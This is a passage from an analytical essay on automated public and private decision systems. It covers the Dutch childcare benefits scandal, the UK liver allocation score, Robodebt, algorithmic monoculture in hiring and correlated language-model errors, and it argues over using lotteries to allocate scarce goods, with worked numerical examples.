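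Official inquiries blame people and laws much more than software. The Dutch House of Representatives published two reports, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) and *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law"). The second found causes in all three branches of government. Parliament passed laws that treated small mistakes as fraud, officials acted unlawfully, and judges failed to protect people even though they knew what the policy was doing. *Blind voor mens en recht* also criticises the risk profiling, as one of several failings. It found that officials could justify spending on fraud control by the money they would recover, so the amount recovered became a target, as in Australia, and officials had an incentive to look for fraud even where there was none.

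Parents could appeal to the courts, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court read the law as requiring full repayment. It then ruled that the same law allowed proportionate repayment. For years, experienced judges had seen the facts of each case and made no exceptions. People who expect human review to protect applicants whom a system misjudges have to explain why it failed here.

Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud and told to repay thousands of euros each, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The NL Times reports that this hardship contributed to child protection agencies taking some children from their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. Ministers have also worked on a reform that would pay childcare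 providers directly, so that parents would be less likely to run up such debts. But the 2024 inquiry warned that the underlying patterns remained and that the same thing could happen again.

### Who gets the liver

Since March 2018, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, Britain has offered most livers from brain-dead donors through a national list that ranks patients by how much life each is estimated to gain. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that the Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how long the patient would survive over the next five years with and without the liver. The score is the difference between the two predictions, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver first.

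Many other countries, including Australia, instead give priority mainly to the patients most likely to die while waiting. A third approach would favour those likely to live longest after the operation. An invented example shows how much the three approaches can differ.

| Patient | Years alive in the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
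|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Aged 62 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Aged 55, very ill | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4 |

The 55-year-old ranks first on urgency, the 30-year-old on survival after the operation, and the 62-year-old on the five-year gain. If the score counted the whole lifetime, the liver would go to the 30-year-old. The five-year limit is practical because longer predictions are less reliable, but it excludes the decades that a young patient might gain later.

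Researchers have found signs of this problem in the real score. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia and colleagues report that livers shifted from younger to older patients after the score was introduced. In their modelling, older patients scored higher than younger ones with equally severe disease. In 2023, Attia and other colleagues had also pointed out that the formula could implausibly predict that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise similar patient who didn't have cancer. That would lower the cancer patient's score and push them down the list.

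The score has also done some of what its designers wanted. Before 2018, transplant units decided for themselves which of their patients would get a liver. A simulation had predicted that ranking by benefit would reduce deaths on the waiting list and add the most years of life. Attia and colleagues report that short-term deaths on the list did fall, and that death rates became more equal across age groups. Nobody has reliably counted the young patients who died because the score ranked them too low, partly because the livers they would have received went to other people and kept them alive.

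The system allows exceptions, but mostly in categories defined in advance. Patients who may die within days go on a separate urgent list, and certain conditions that the score handles badly have special arrangements. Surgeons can also refuse a liver for the patient the system selects, but it then goes to the next person on the list, so they can't redirect it to a patient of their own whom they consider more deserving.

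Of the three cases, this is the best evidence for claim 3, that the objective omits things of value, because the system works as intended and the omission is in the score. A longer horizon would help the 30-year-old without changing how the system uses the scores to choose a recipient. It might also harm the 62-year-old, so choosing the horizon is a moral decision as well as a technical one. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues that benefit scores could save years of life, but accepts that specialists haven't agreed whether allocation should consider benefit at all. Some are uneasy about using predicted survival after a transplant to decide who receives a liver.

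### What inquiries leave uncounted

Governments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so systems that work well don't appear in the evidence. The failure rate also depends on how many systems exist. If three had caused scandals, that would be 10% of 30 systems but 0.1% of 3,000. In Australia, nobody outside government can list all the systems in use. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports a review of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, of which only four disclosed that they did so.

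The cases also don't show what officials would have done without the system, though there is a partial answer for Robodebt. Officers used to review about 20,000 discrepancies a year, choosing the largest and most likely overpayments, and checked with the recipient or the employer before raising a debt. The new scheme took on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year. For most people, then, the realistic alternative to an automated debt was no review at all. Some of them owed money that the old system would never have recovered.

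In the Netherlands, the law would still have ruined families without the risk model. The liver allocation system is compared with transplant units that made their own choices, and a fall in deaths after 2018 could partly reflect better surgery or more donors. A government could learn more by introducing a system in some randomly chosen offices first and comparing them with the rest. The Australian scheme grew from about 1,000 people in its limited release to 20,000 notices a week without a proper evaluation of the pilot.

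### When everyone uses the same model

If the score used for a national liver list ranks a patient too low for one liver, it will probably rank them too low for the next. Inquiries into single decisions can miss this pattern. The same can happen to job applicants under a monoculture, when many employers use one model.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) if their errors are independent, but 20% if they share one model. Good applicants average two wrong rejections each in both cases. Under the shared model, however, 20% of them get no offers, while the other 80% get ten each and can accept only one. If five of the employers switched to a second model whose errors are independent of the first's, the chance of rejection by all ten would fall to 4%.

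Employers can also lose when they all use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that take turns, in random order, hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either a shared algorithm or its own independent evaluator. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than any evaluator and every firm has good reason to use it, the firms together may hire worse people than if none of them had used it.

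A small example shows why. Two firms in turn each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The software ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A manager ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. If both firms use the software, one of them hires her whenever it ranks her in the top two, which is 80% of the time. If both use their own managers, the first manager picks her 50% of the time, and when he misses her, the second picks her from the remaining two 65% of the time, so one of the firms hires her 82.5% of the time. But each firm is more likely to hire her itself if it uses the software, whatever its rival does. Its chances are as follows.

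| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the software | 47.5% | 40% |

Both firms therefore buy the software, and each one's chance of hiring the best candidate falls from 41.25% to 40%. A second manager may notice her when the first misses her, which a second copy of the software can't do. If the software ranked her in its top two 90% of the time, though, the firms would do better sharing it than using two managers.

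Other work finds benefits as well as harms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a study by Peng and Garg of markets in which applicants and employers both have preferences. They found that a shared model can help applicants find good matches, but makes results more uneven for some. An applicant the model ranks highly can choose among all the employers. The harm to applicants as a group is also limited, because if ten employers have ten vacancies and fill them all, ten people get jobs whether or not the employers share a model. Sharing a model changes who gets those jobs and whether the same people are left out year after year.

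*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text. It measured how often every system failed on the same input, whereas most audits measure how often a single system fails. These shared failures were more common than independent errors would predict. When one system improved, it rarely did better on the inputs that all of them had got wrong. In a separate comparison of skin diagnoses, the models' results showed racial disparities that the human results did not. The main data came from tests of rented software, so the audit shows that these products fail together but not how many people lost a job or a loan as a result.

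### Shared errors among language models

Buying from different companies may not protect employers from the problem, because those companies' models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to err together, but so did the more accurate models from different developers. Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

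Copies of one model are more alike still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents that ran on the same model bet on 50 questions. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of n forecasters, then their average is as reliable as that of about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ = 0.68 and n = 10, this comes to 1.4. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for a single agent, a difference well within the margin of error. In effect, the extra nine added nothing. The correlation varied from 0.59 for copies of a Llama model to 0.83 for copies of a Mistral model. As its title suggests, the paper blames the kind of training on human preferences that also makes models' writing more alike.

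*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that how much of this counts as monoculture depends on the baseline for comparison, and that estimates can virtually disappear when the baseline, models or questions change. Employers who share nothing can still reject the same applicants, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose the ten employers each misjudge 2% of good applicants with ordinary CVs and 38% of those with unusual ones, and that half of good applicants are in each group. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant rises to about 1 in 32,000, roughly 300 times what it would be if all cases were equally difficult.

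A researcher who ignored how hard some CVs are to assess would blame the software for this. The cause matters when deciding whether to break up a monopoly supplier, because ten different models might all make mistakes on the same CVs. It matters less to the applicant, who has no job either way and the same reason to want at least one employer to assess her differently.

### Drawing lots

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, argues that a single arbitrary decision is often not wrong. If one shop hires only people whose surnames begin with a vowel, other applicants can look for work elsewhere, and private employers don't generally owe applicants a good reason. It becomes wrong when the same arbitrary rule shuts people out of a large part of the labour market. A model may reject someone because of a quirk in its training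 data when equally accurate models might have accepted her, so nothing justifies excluding her from so many jobs at once.

This is the strongest moral argument for claim 5, that repeated use narrows the options open to a whole population. It holds even if the model is as accurate as a person and no employer has done anything wrong, but it requires a judgement about which reasons are arbitrary. If every hospital refuses to employ a surgeon whose hands shake, she is excluded from the profession, but for a good reason.

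Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness, and Jain, Creel and Wilson develop the idea in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), drawing on Broome's argument that people can have claims to a good even when there isn't enough for everyone. A lottery gives everyone with a claim a chance, whereas a fixed ranking gives nothing to the person just below the cutoff. If many institutions keep choosing the same people, they also learn nothing about the others.

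Suppose an employer has five places left and ten applicants with nearly equal scores. The top five have an average predicted success rate of 0.62 and the rest an average of 0.60. Drawing lots among all ten lowers the expected success rate by only 0.01. If ten employers do the same independently, each applicant has a 50% chance with each employer, and all ten turn her down about once in a thousand times. With a shared ranking and no lottery, all ten employers would turn down everyone in the lower five every time.

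The main objection is that a lottery can't help the people the model underrates most. If a quirk in the data gives a good applicant a score of 0.10, she never reaches the draw at any of the ten employers. Widening the draw to include her would also admit many applicants whose low scores are correct. Employers could sometimes do better by choosing at random among several equally accurate models, because one of them might give her a high score. This wouldn't work if all the models lacked the information that shows she is a good applicant.

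Lotteries also become harder to defend as the differences grow. Compared with always choosing the 62-year-old in the liver example, choosing at random between the 62-year-old and the 30-year-old would lose an average of 0.4 years of life by the five-year measure but gain an average of nine by the lifetime measure. Whether randomness is wasteful therefore depends on whether the objective was right. Jain and his co-authors limit their proposal to scarce goods, so it offers little guidance on Robodebt, where nobody had to receive a false debt.

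The employment office could use a lottery to choose between the forklift and bookkeeping courses for applicants it cannot tell apart. This would lower expected employment by only about one percentage point. But the man with the bad back would still have a 50% chance of being assigned to the forklift course, so the caseworker should ask about his back before she draws.
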